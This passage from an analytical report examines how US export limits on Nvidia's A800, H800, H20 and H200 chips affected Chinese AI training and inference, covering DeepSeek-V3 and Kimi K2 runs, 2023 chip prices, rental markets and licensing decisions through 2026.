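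Nvidia's benchmark had an advantage because it forced the tokens to spread evenly over the experts. In real training, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the chips with less work wait for the busier ones. Slower links cannot have made DeepSeek's run faster, so the difference must come from software and layout. DeepSeek tuned its program for one model on one cluster, whereas Megatron Core has to work for many models. Good tuning can therefore outweigh the H800's disadvantage, though this comparison can't tell us how fast DeepSeek's own program would have run on H100s.

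### The $5.6 million estimate

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks the run into three stages and prices them at an assumed rental rate of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training after that, to follow instructions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
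| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The later hardware paper gives a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, which provides a check on the largest item. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days. On 2,048 chips, that is 2.67 million chip-hours, within 0.2 per cent of DeepSeek's figure.

The estimate covers only the final run. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. Zhao and colleagues describe some of this work. Before using 8-bit training for V3, the team tested it on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters and found an accuracy loss of less than 0.25 per cent compared with 16-bit training. It tested the other techniques on small models in the same way. The estimate also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting data, and it includes the purchase of the cluster only as far as a rental price reflects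 it.

These gaps matter when comparing the H800 with the H100. If slow links made the run 10 per cent longer, they would account for about 250,000 chip-hours, or $500,000 at DeepSeek's rate. The time engineers spent adapting the model may have cost more, and the $5.6 million includes none of it.

V3's low cost also comes mostly from its mixture-of-experts design. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training takes 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3 405B. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so Llama needed about ten times as much arithmetic, and V3 would have been far cheaper to train on either chip.

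### Kimi K2 and other runs

Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, trained an even larger model, Kimi K2, on H800s without several of DeepSeek's adaptations. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, uses 32.6 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), each server had eight H800s and eight 400-gigabit network links, this time using a form of Ethernet.

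| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Chips sharing a layer's experts | 64 | 16 |
| Tensor parallelism in training | No | No |
| DualPipe | Yes | No |
| Limit on servers per token | Yes | No |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Yes | No |

Moonshot rejected DualPipe because it doubles the memory needed for parameters and gradients, which was too much for a trillion-parameter model. It used a standard pipeline schedule and started more batches at the beginning, so that there was always other work to do while tokens moved between chips. It saw signs in early tests that 8-bit arithmetic could make the model worse, so it used 8-bit numbers only to store some activations.

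Moonshot had a different problem with overlap. It gave K2 half as many attention heads (parallel attention calculations) as V3 to reduce the computation needed to run the finished model on long texts. Attention then took less time, which left less calculation to overlap with the expert traffic. Moonshot therefore spread each layer's experts over only 16 chips, the smallest group it considered feasible. Sixteen chips fill two servers, so a token can have experts in only one server besides its own, which makes DeepSeek's four-server rule unnecessary.

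Moonshot reports that expert communication fully overlapped with calculation in the main phase of each step. If so, faster links would have saved no waiting time in that phase. This is the most direct evidence from a large H800 run that engineers could work around the NVLink cut, and Moonshot did so without DeepSeek's most elaborate methods. But Moonshot didn't publish K2's MFU, chip-hours or cluster size, so outsiders can't check how efficient the run was. If it ran at 40 per cent of 16-bit peak, K2 would have needed about 2.1 million H800-hours, somewhat less than V3.

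Other published H800 runs involved reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. The Chinese company MiniMax reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that this stage took three weeks on 512 H800s, and that renting them cost about $530,000. DeepSeek also used 512 H800s to turn V3 into R1, its reasoning model. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, it reports that training took 198 hours for a first version, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours for R1 itself. The whole project cost $294,000 by its account, not counting the cost of training V3.

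Those two runs provide little evidence about NVLink. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the H800 has the same memory bandwidth as the H100. The runs also used a quarter as many chips as V3 and started from models that had already been through the part of training that uses the most compute.

By contrast, the A800 run described in *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) kept tensor parallelism. It trained a model with 52 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens using 896 chips. Four chips shared each layer, the pipeline had two stages, and 112 copies of the model worked in parallel. The run took about two months, including interruptions. Assuming 60 days, the chips averaged about 43 per cent of their peak speed. With four chips sharing each layer, the slowdown formula gives a loss of only about 1 per cent for the A800.

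### What the leading Chinese models of 2026 ran on

H800s remained in use long after legal sales ended in October 2023. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, on H800 clusters with the same network it used for K2, according to the technical report quoted on a reference page titled *Kimi K2.5*.

For most newer models, the best public evidence of the training hardware comes from the published parameters. Will DePue studied them in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026). Training starts from random numbers whose pattern depends partly on how many streaming multiprocessors the chip has, and traces of that pattern survive in the finished model. DePue looked for combinations of chip and starting settings that would reproduce those traces. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose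 developers had disclosed their hardware.

It found that four laboratories had moved from Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100's generation, to its later Blackwell chips. Exporting those Blackwell chips to China requires a US licence.

| Laboratory | Latest model matching Hopper | First model matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash and V4-Pro, April 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
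| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 |

The pattern identifies the chip that created a model's starting values. The model was probably trained on the same kind of chip. DePue can't tell where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules. From the models' sizes and training data, DePue estimates that each Blackwell run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months.

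The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match the pattern left by Hopper chips. The H800, the H100 module and the H200 leave the same pattern, so only a developer's disclosure can show whether a model was trained on H800s. In DePue's table of the four laboratories that switched, developers disclosed the chip for only three models, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, and named the H800 each time.

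Developers who use Chinese chips have more reason to publicise it. China Telecom trained the 285-billion-parameter Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips*. Meituan attributes its LongCat-2.0 to "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of specialised AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in it. Shen (2026) reports in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that a growing number of Chinese laboratories are trying domestic chips for earlier phases of training.

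DeepSeek's models are also moving toward Chinese chips, though so far the evidence concerns later stages of training. The Shenzhen government said a Huawei-led team used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for further training of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Feng (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*) describes Chinese chips as successful at inference but still struggling with training. Industry sources cited by TechNode say DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Ascend chips (2026, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*).

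### Did the limit matter?

The cap on link speed may have barely mattered. Two laboratories trained models with 671 billion and 1.04 trillion parameters on H800s, and each found a different way to hide most of the communication. DeepSeek's H800s calculated faster than Nvidia's H100s did on the same model. Most of the adaptations would have been worthwhile on H100s too.

Another interpretation is that the cap made training harder in ways that success stories leave out. DeepSeek's engineers rewrote communication software at a low level, changed how the model chooses experts and developed a number format that they then abandoned. A less skilled team might have kept a standard layout with tensor parallelism and accepted the longer training time. DeepSeek also trained on a small cluster, while Meta used up to eight times as many chips to train Llama 3 405B. Zhao and colleagues designed DeepSeek's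 network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

However, the small cluster is weak evidence against the H800 itself. DeepSeek doesn't say which constraints it means, but the October 2023 sales ban would have stopped it from buying more H800s, while slow NVLink would not. The same distinction applies to more recent complaints. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that in December 2026 MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint. That is a shortage of computing power overall, and Yan did not blame slow links.

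On the narrower question of link speed, the first reading fits the evidence better, at least for skilled teams training mixture-of-experts models. The time lost was probably small, and part of the cost was engineering work whose price nobody has estimated. Some of that work had lasting value, since DeepSeek could reuse its software and other companies adopted it.

A run of DeepSeek's program on H100s, with the team free to choose a new layout for them, could change this judgement. So could an account of H800 projects that failed, ran late or never started because the links were too slow. Laboratories publish reports on models they are proud of, so the known runs come mostly from teams that overcame the slow links.

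## Prices and the cost of useful computing

DeepSeek and Moonshot avoided most of the delay that slow links might have caused on their H800s. But even a chip that loses no time can be a poor purchase if it costs too much. The cost of each unit of useful computing is the system's lifetime cost divided by the work it completes, which is the inverse of the earlier cost-effectiveness formula.

SemiAnalysis applies this method to inference. In July 2026 it estimated that an H100 cost $1.17 an hour for a cloud provider that owns the chip. Its *MiniMax M3 428B · 每美元性能* lists a cost of $0.39 per million tokens on such a chip when each user receives 52 tokens per second, which implies about 3 million tokens an hour. If slower links made the same work take 15 per cent longer, a million tokens would cost $0.45.

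### How much cheaper a slower chip has to be

Suppose a cluster of H100s costs $100 million over its life, and the chips make up half of that. An H800 cluster of the same size that takes 15 per cent longer on every job completes 87 per cent as much work (1 ÷ 1.15) in the same time. To match the H100 cluster's cost per unit of work, it must cost $87 million. The network, building and electricity cost about the same for both clusters, so the $13 million saving has to come from the $50 million spent on chips, a cut of 26 per cent.

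If jobs take a fraction s longer and chips are a fraction c of the total cost, the chip price has to fall by a fraction s ÷ (1 + s) ÷ c to keep the cost of each job the same. The table shows the cut needed for the losses calculated for the A800 (3 per cent) and the H800 (15 per cent), and for the top of Rao's forecast (30 per cent).

| Extra time | Cut needed in total cost | Cut in chip price, chips half of cost | Cut in chip price, chips two-thirds of cost |
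|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| 15% | 13.0% | 26% | 20% |
| 30% | 23% | 46% | 35% |

The assumption that the chip makes up half of the total cost is reasonable for a large buyer. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* uses an owner's cost of $1.30 an hour for an H100 in August 2025, or about $45,600 over four years of continuous running. In *Nvidia's AI GPUs Are Selling for up to $70,000 in China*, Shilov reports that an American reseller listed a card at $30,603 in 2023. Shilov calls it an H800, but Nvidia made that chip for China, so it was probably an H100. At that price the chip would be two-thirds of the four-year total, but a company that buys thousands pays less per chip, so its share would be smaller.

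The calculation is simpler for renters because rent covers the whole system. A chip that takes 15 per cent longer to do the same work is therefore worth 13 per cent less per hour.

### Where the 2023 prices came from

The most convenient set of prices comes from *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023), by Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They call the A800 and H800 "less cost-effective than their original counterparts". They take the normal retail price to be $10,000 for an A100, $15,000 for an A800 and $35,000 for an H100, and cite a report of A800s selling in China for $36,500 during the shortage. On these figures the A800 normally cost 50 per cent more than the A100 it was made from, which is a reason to doubt them.

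The A100 price is the best supported. *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Ye, Kirton and Lin, 2023) reports that vendors in Shenzhen were asking $20,000 for an A100, which it describes as double the usual price. A buyer in Hong Kong reported offers of $19,150, without warranty or support.

The $15,000 price for the A800 was abnormally high. It probably comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Cut-Down A800 AI GPU Price Reaches An All Time High*, which reports a price of 110,000 yuan ($15,211) when rumours of a ban had caused panic in the Chinese market. Grunewald and Aird therefore seem to have used one shortage price as the baseline for measuring another.

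The $36,500 A800 is probably a mistake. It goes back to Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA AI GPU Demand Blows Up, Chip Prices Increase By 40%*, who gives the A800's price as 252,000 yuan. But the Taiwanese technology site 電腦王阿達, retelling the same reports, gives $12,000 for the A800, $15,000 for the A100 and $36,500, again 252,000 yuan, for the H100. The second version is far more plausible, since other sources put the A800 between 90,000 and 120,000 yuan throughout that spring and summer. The 140 per cent premium that Grunewald and Aird calculate for the A800 then disappears. (Their H100 premium has a smaller slip. They compare $42,000 with $35,000 and call the difference 25 per cent, but it is 20.)

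Shortages reportedly inflated the prices published in 2023, and bulk buyers probably got large discounts. Both caveats matter more than the figures themselves.

### The A800's price against the A100's

電腦王阿達 also reports that between December 2022 and mid-April 2023 the price of the A100 rose 37.5 per cent and that of the A800 rose 20 per cent. The April prices of 103,000 and 83,000 yuan therefore imply December prices of about 75,000 yuan for an A100 and 69,000 for an A800, which made the A800 about 8 per cent cheaper. Earlier sections estimated that the A800 takes 3 to 5.5 per cent longer to do the same work. If chips are half of a system's cost, a discount of 6 to 10 per cent would compensate a buyer for that extra time. The December price gap was therefore about right, although the evidence is weak because it depends on two second-hand percentages.

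By April the A800 was about 20 per cent cheaper than the A100, because the price of the A100, which Nvidia could no longer supply to China, had risen faster. At those prices the A800 was the better buy inside China. But in May, Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA’s Downgraded A800 GPU For China Hits Retail For 100,000 RMB* that the A800 cost as much as the A100 or more. 李 (2023) wrote in *英伟达* that the A100's price rose 68.75 per cent from December to 1 August, which would put it at about 126,000 yuan, or $17,500.

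In July 2023, when the press reported that Washington might ban the A800, the standard price of a card rose from about 90,000 to nearly 110,000 yuan in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's A800 Compute GPU Price Jumps 20% on Export Fears*. TMTPost's *Nvidia A800 Price in China Said to Raised by More Than 30%* cites a dealer who said that "everyone is reluctant to sell" and that the rise had taken about a week. The price change caused by the rumour was two to three times as large as the slower links had justified.

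### The H800's price

Evidence on the H800 is poorer. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Plans to Reduce Production of A800 AI GPUs* puts its price at 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, and Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Explosive AI Growth Leads To Increased GPU Prices, Limited Supply* puts the H100 at slightly more than 250,000 yuan. These figures suggest that the H800 sold at almost no discount to the H100, but some of the "H100" prices may really be for H800s, because Chinese buyers could not legally import the H100 and the press had already confused it with the A800.

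Shilov lists July 2023 prices of 120,000, 250,000, 300,000 and 500,000 yuan for the A800 and H800. He only presumes that the lowest was for an A800 and the highest, about $70,000, for an H800. He advises readers to treat the prices with caution, since Nvidia doesn't comment on them. Press reports also rarely distinguish cards from SXM modules, which calculate faster. The table lists the prices with their dates.

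| Date (2023) | Chip and market | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | A800, China | 83,000 yuan ($12,000) | 電腦王阿達 |
| April | A100, China | 103,000 yuan ($15,000) | 電腦王阿達 |
| May | A800, China | 100,000 yuan | Mujtaba |
| June | A100, Hong Kong and Shenzhen | $19,150–20,000 | Ye and colleagues |
| July | A800, China, large orders | Over 100,000 yuan | TMTPost |
| July | A800, China, small orders | 110,000 yuan or more | TMTPost |
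| Mid-2023 | H800, China | 250,000 yuan ($35,000) | Wccftech |
| July | Probably H100 card, United States | $30,603 | Shilov |

The H100 was scarce outside China too. In April 2023 at least six eBay sellers offered it, and EqualOcean reports prices above $40,000. Comparing chip prices in China with the H100's price abroad therefore means comparing two prices set during shortages.

The H800 delivered about 14 per cent more training per yuan than the A800, though Wccftech thought its high price was putting Chinese buyers off. It cost 2.3 times as much, at 250,000 yuan against 110,000, but by the calculation in an earlier section it trained a large model 2.6 times as fast. This comparison leaves out the savings from needing fewer servers. On chip cost alone, the A800 was slightly better value at its earlier price of 90,000 yuan.

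### What the largest companies ordered

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of GPUs for 2024, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2023). The first order works out at $10,000 per chip, a third less than a small buyer was paying in July and the same as the usual price of an A100. This may reflect a bulk discount, or the companies may have agreed the price before the shortage. According to Nvidia in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023), such customers often order many months ahead.

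The number of chips that $5 billion bought is less certain. Grunewald and Aird estimate about 500,000, assuming that the 2024 order was also for A800s at $10,000 each, but they say it could be as low as 200,000 if much of the money went on H800s. The lower end looks more likely. They cite an estimate that Nvidia made about 1.5 million A100s a year and far fewer A800s, so making 400,000 A800s in one year would have required a large expansion. Wccftech reported that Nvidia instead planned to make fewer A800s to promote the H800.

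ByteDance's order of about 100,000 A100s and H800s for $1 billion is another widely repeated figure. It probably overlaps with the first figure, so the two shouldn't be added together. The order averages about $10,000 per chip, so at the prices above it could have included very few H800s.

Orders also can't be counted as deliveries. On 1 November 2023, two weeks after BIS published the rule that ended sales of both chips, Fortune (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia might have to cancel more than $5 billion of planned shipments to China. Any total for the chips that reached Chinese customers before the ban is therefore an estimate, such as the "hundreds of thousands" given by Patel and colleagues.

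Lotus Health (莲花健康), a smaller buyer, is a food company moving into the computing business. On 27 September 2023 it signed a contract to buy 330 GPU servers for 693 million yuan, or 2.1 million each. By late March 2024 the supplier had delivered 12 of them, according to the company's stock-exchange filing, *关于转型算力业务相关进展情况的公告* (2024). The company blamed tighter US sanctions for the uncertainty over the rest. If each server held eight H800s, the price was 262,500 yuan per chip including the rest of the server, so the chips themselves cost somewhat less.

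電腦王阿達 reports that Chinese customers, who had normally waited three months for their orders, now faced a wait of at least six, because Nvidia wanted to serve its partners outside China first. Comparisons of chip prices leave out what a company loses by starting to train a model half a year late.

### Rents

Rental prices vary as much as purchase prices for reasons unrelated to speed, although they should be better evidence because they include the whole system and many customers pay them.

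In 2024 the Financial Times found four small Chinese providers renting out a server with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, against about $10 in the United States (summarised in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* and TechRadar's *Report claims renting slower Nvidia AI GPUs is cheaper in China*). The chip was 40 per cent cheaper to use in China even though the United States had barred its export there. TechRadar attributes this to plentiful resold chips that had got round the rules. Alibaba and ByteDance, which avoided such chips, charged rates similar to Amazon's $15 to $32 an hour. Rents for similar machines within China therefore differed by a factor of at least two and a half. Cheap power or land from a local government would also lower rents without making a chip any faster.

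By mid-2026 the discount had gone, and the Financial Times found that rents in China matched or exceeded American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The United States had tightened enforcement, and Chinese customs were blocking chips that the US government had approved. The price of a server built on A100s, a six-year-old design, had risen from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000. If the server held eight chips, the higher price came to 75,000 yuan per chip, about the same as the estimated price of a new A100 in December 2022 given above.

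Two developers' accounts give similar rents for the H800. DeepSeek assumed $2 per chip-hour for V3, and MiniMax's bill for reinforcement learning works out at $2.05. An H100 on a one-year contract rented for $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. If rents matched useful work, an H800 that took 15 per cent longer than an H100 to do the same job should have rented for about $1.48 at the first date and $2.04 at the second. MiniMax's rent, from the first half of 2025, was well above $1.48, but contract lengths and markets differ too much to tell whether the H800 rented at a premium or a discount.

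The H100's rental price has moved mostly because of shortage. SemiAnalysis' estimate of the owner's cost fell from $1.30 an hour in August 2025 to $1.17 in July 2026, while the rent rose by 38 per cent over a shorter period within that time. The margin above cost rose from roughly 30 to 100 per cent.

H800s were still in demand nearly three years after legal sales ended. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), which publishes Chinese rents for Nvidia chips, including the A100 (SMM, 2026), reported on 24 July 2026 that rents had surged across Nvidia's range and that the H100's had reached a new high. A week later, SMM reported that the highest H800 rent in the Beijing region had also risen, and linked tight supply to scattered subletting.

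### Separating price from speed

Running the break-even method in reverse shows how much of a Chinese buyer's extra cost came from the price and how much from the slower links. The table compares several 2023 purchases with the flagship at its usual price abroad, assumed to be $10,000 for the A100 and $35,000 for the H100. It also assumes that chips make up half the cost of the flagship system. The slowdowns are the estimates from earlier sections for models trained with tensor parallelism.

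| Purchase | Extra cost from chip price | Extra cost from slower links | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 at $10,000 (large order) | 0% | 3–5.5% | 3–5.5% |
| A800 at $12,000 (April) | 10% | 3–5.5% | 13–16% |
| A800 at $15,000 (July) | 25% | 3–5.5% | 29–32% |
| H800 at $35,000 (mid-2023) | 0% | 8–15% | 8–15% |
| H800 at $70,000 (highest price, July) | 50% | 8–15% | 62–73% |

In July 2023, scarcity added at least four times as much to the cost of useful computing for a small company buying A800s as the slower links did. If the four internet giants really paid $10,000 per chip, they got A800s at the A100's usual price, and their only added cost was a small one from the slower links.

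With the H800, the answer depends more on how the engineers trained their models. A team that kept tensor parallelism across eight chips and paid $35,000 per chip lost more to slow links than to the price, but one that trained as DeepSeek or Moonshot did lost almost nothing to the links, so any extra cost came from the price and the wait. The price difference also depends on the baseline. A $35,000 H800 was 14 per cent more expensive than the American card at $30,603, which adds 7 per cent to the cost of the system.

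Nvidia had little reason to discount the variants enough to make up for their slower links. Grunewald and Aird note that the variants were made with the same production processes as the flagships, and that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, was running those processes at full capacity. Every A800 therefore took the place of an A100 that Nvidia could have sold elsewhere at full price. Grunewald and Aird are probably right that the variants gave less computing per dollar, but the prices they collected mostly reflect the shortage. The chips themselves account for a loss of a few per cent with the A800 and, with the H800, anything from almost nothing to about 15 per cent in well-run training.

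## The chips sold to China after the link-speed limit was dropped

When BIS stopped counting link speed in October 2023, Nvidia no longer needed to slow NVLink on chips for China, but it had to cut computing speed instead. Its next chip for China, the H20, has full-speed NVLink and more memory than the H100, but only 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed. The table compares the H20 with the H800 and with the H200, which was not cut down for China and has the H100's computing speed with larger and faster memory. The United States began licensing the H200 for China two years after the H20 appeared. All figures are for SXM modules.

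| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 989 | 148 | 989 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| NVLink, two-way | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) give the same memory size for the H20 but say it offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. That figure can't refer to computing speed, because the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's.

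Nvidia again designed a chip to fall just under the limits. The H20's TPP is 1.3 per cent below 2,400, the level at which the 2023 rule starts to require notification for most chips. If its die is the same size as the H100's, its performance density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 that would also have required notification.

### Why the H20 is slow at training

The table uses the earlier calculation for a model as wide as GPT-3 to show what Nvidia gave up. It gives the time per layer in milliseconds, on the same assumptions (eight chips sharing each layer, half of peak speed, no overlap).

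| Chip | Calculation | Transfers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 5.6 | 1.76 | 7.4 |
| H20 | 37.6 | 0.78 | 38.4 |

Compared with the H800, the H20 spends one millisecond less on transfers but 32 more on calculation, so it takes 5.2 times as long. It also takes about twice as long as the A800, which BIS had just banned. Engineers may find it easier to keep a slower chip busy. If the H20 ran at 80 per cent of its peak while the H800 stayed at 50, the H20 would still take 3.3 times as long.

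Training on an H20 takes six times as long as on an H100, and no discount on the chip could make up for that. If chips make up half the cost of an H100 system and the other costs stay the same, training on free H20s would still cost three times as much as training on H100s at full price.

### Why it does better at inference

Inference uses the memory that Nvidia left intact or improved. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, fills 70 GB when stored at one byte per parameter. The chip must also store about 1.3 GB of results for each user with 8,000 tokens of text so far. To produce the next token for every user, the chip reads the parameters once and each user's stored results once.

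| | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left for users' results | 10 GB | 26 GB |
| Users served at once | 7 | 19 |
| Time to read everything | 23.6 ms | 23.7 ms |
| Tokens per second, all users together | about 300 | about 800 |

Each user gets about 42 tokens per second on either chip, but the H20 serves 2.7 times as many users. Its slower arithmetic doesn't slow it down here, because at peak 8-bit speed the calculations for 19 users take about 10 milliseconds, and the chip can do them while it reads from memory.

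This example favours the H20 because the model barely fits on one H800. If an operator spreads the same model over an eight-chip server, the H800s have room for about 430 users and the H20s for about 530. With that many users, the H20s are limited by their computing speed and need 42 milliseconds per token, against 34 for the H800s, including transfers over NVLink. The two servers produce about the same total, roughly 12,800 tokens per second. These idealised figures leave out start-up delays.

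The H20 is also slow at processing the user's prompt (prefill). An 8,000-token prompt requires about 1.2 quadrillion operations, which at peak 8-bit speed take 0.6 seconds on an H800 and four seconds on an H20. Operators can avoid some of this delay by running prefill on other chips and using H20s only for decoding.

Verdict, citing Bloomberg, also described the H20 as weaker than Nvidia's flagships for training but suitable for inference. But the two uses overlap, because reinforcement learning trains a model on text it generates, and a laboratory could use H20s to generate that text.

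### Hunyuan-Large

Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese technology company Tencent released in November 2024, would seem to contradict these calculations if it was trained on H20s. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters, and it uses 52 billion of them for each token. Gupta and colleagues report that, according to the notes published with the model, Tencent trained it on H20s. They conclude that better software can defeat export limits based on hardware.

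The evidence for the H20 comes from those notes. Gupta and colleagues also examined Tencent's training scripts, which use 16-bit arithmetic, eight GPUs per server and direct transfers between GPUs over InfiniBand. They acknowledge that these details only narrow the choice to Nvidia's data-centre chips from the A100's generation onwards. Tencent may also have used different scripts for the original run, since developers often publish scripts to help others adapt a finished model. Its researchers had reported using A100s and H100s in other projects, so it had other chips to choose from.

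Suppose Tencent did train the whole model on H20s. Tencent gives the training data as 7 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter for each token, that takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Chips running at half their peak speed would need the following:

- H20: 8.2 million chip-hours, or 34 days on 10,000 chips
- H800: 1.2 million chip-hours, or 34 days on 1,500 chips

A company of Tencent's size could manage the first, so a successful run would not contradict the calculation. It would show that a rich buyer can make up for slow chips by using more of them, at several times the cost. Gupta and colleagues list methods that make training more efficient, such as dividing the model's data among chips to save memory, but engineers can use all of them on H100s too, so they don't close the gap between the two chips.

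### The April 2025 licence requirement

The H20 stayed legal for about a year and a half. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and on 14 April it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's stock-market filing, the requirement covers the H20 and any other chip that achieves the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof".

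BIS had therefore brought link speed back into the controls 18 months after dropping it, this time alongside memory bandwidth. The notice contains no numbers and no limit on computing speed. On a plain reading, a chip needs a licence if it matches the H20 in either link speed or memory bandwidth. The H800 is below the H20 in both, so this notice alone would not have covered it, although the 2023 limit on TPP did.

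The government's stated concern was that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one, according to the filing as quoted by the financial news site TipRanks. This concern fits the requirement's wording, since fast links matter most when many chips work together. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308.

Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales, about a tenth of its revenue, for the quarter that ended on 27 April. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

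### Approval without sales

Three months later, the administration told Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Fortune (2025) presents the change as part of a trade truce with China. In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that by the end of that month the administration had still not published a regulation to put this into effect. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the previous quarter but thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next one if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

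Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s. Large orders never arrived, which Nvidia blamed on geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to a summary of its November 2025 earnings call by VectorShift, a software company. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security risks in the chip, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it.

Chinese companies had bought the H20 in large numbers when both governments allowed it, so the fall in sales from $4.6 billion to $50 million is weak evidence of how useful the chip was.

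### Selling the H200 whole

After a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2025, President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Neither limit concerns the links between chips. The H200 qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, only just qualifies.

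EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the conditions BIS attached to the licences. Applicants had to show that their exports would not reduce the supply of chips to US customers, that the Chinese buyers had screening procedures, and that the chips had passed independent tests in the United States. The first condition addresses the competition for factory capacity that Grunewald and Aird noticed with the A800.

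AsiaOne reports that the United States also replaced the 15 per cent share with a 25 per cent tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to China. The tariff, which goes to the US Treasury, affects cost-effectiveness much as a slow link does. If Nvidia passed all of it on to H200 buyers and chips made up half of a system's cost, the system would cost 12.5 per cent more for the same work, within the 8 to 15 per cent estimated for the H800's slower links.

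### Licences approved and chips delivered

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the government normally keeps secret. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) puts the exact number at 879,868. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. The largest buyers named in the press are listed below, with subsidiaries counted under their parent companies.

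| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

These add up to 572,000 chips, 65 per cent of the total. If every approved chip had the computing speed of an H200, the licences would cover as much computing as 5.9 million H20s.

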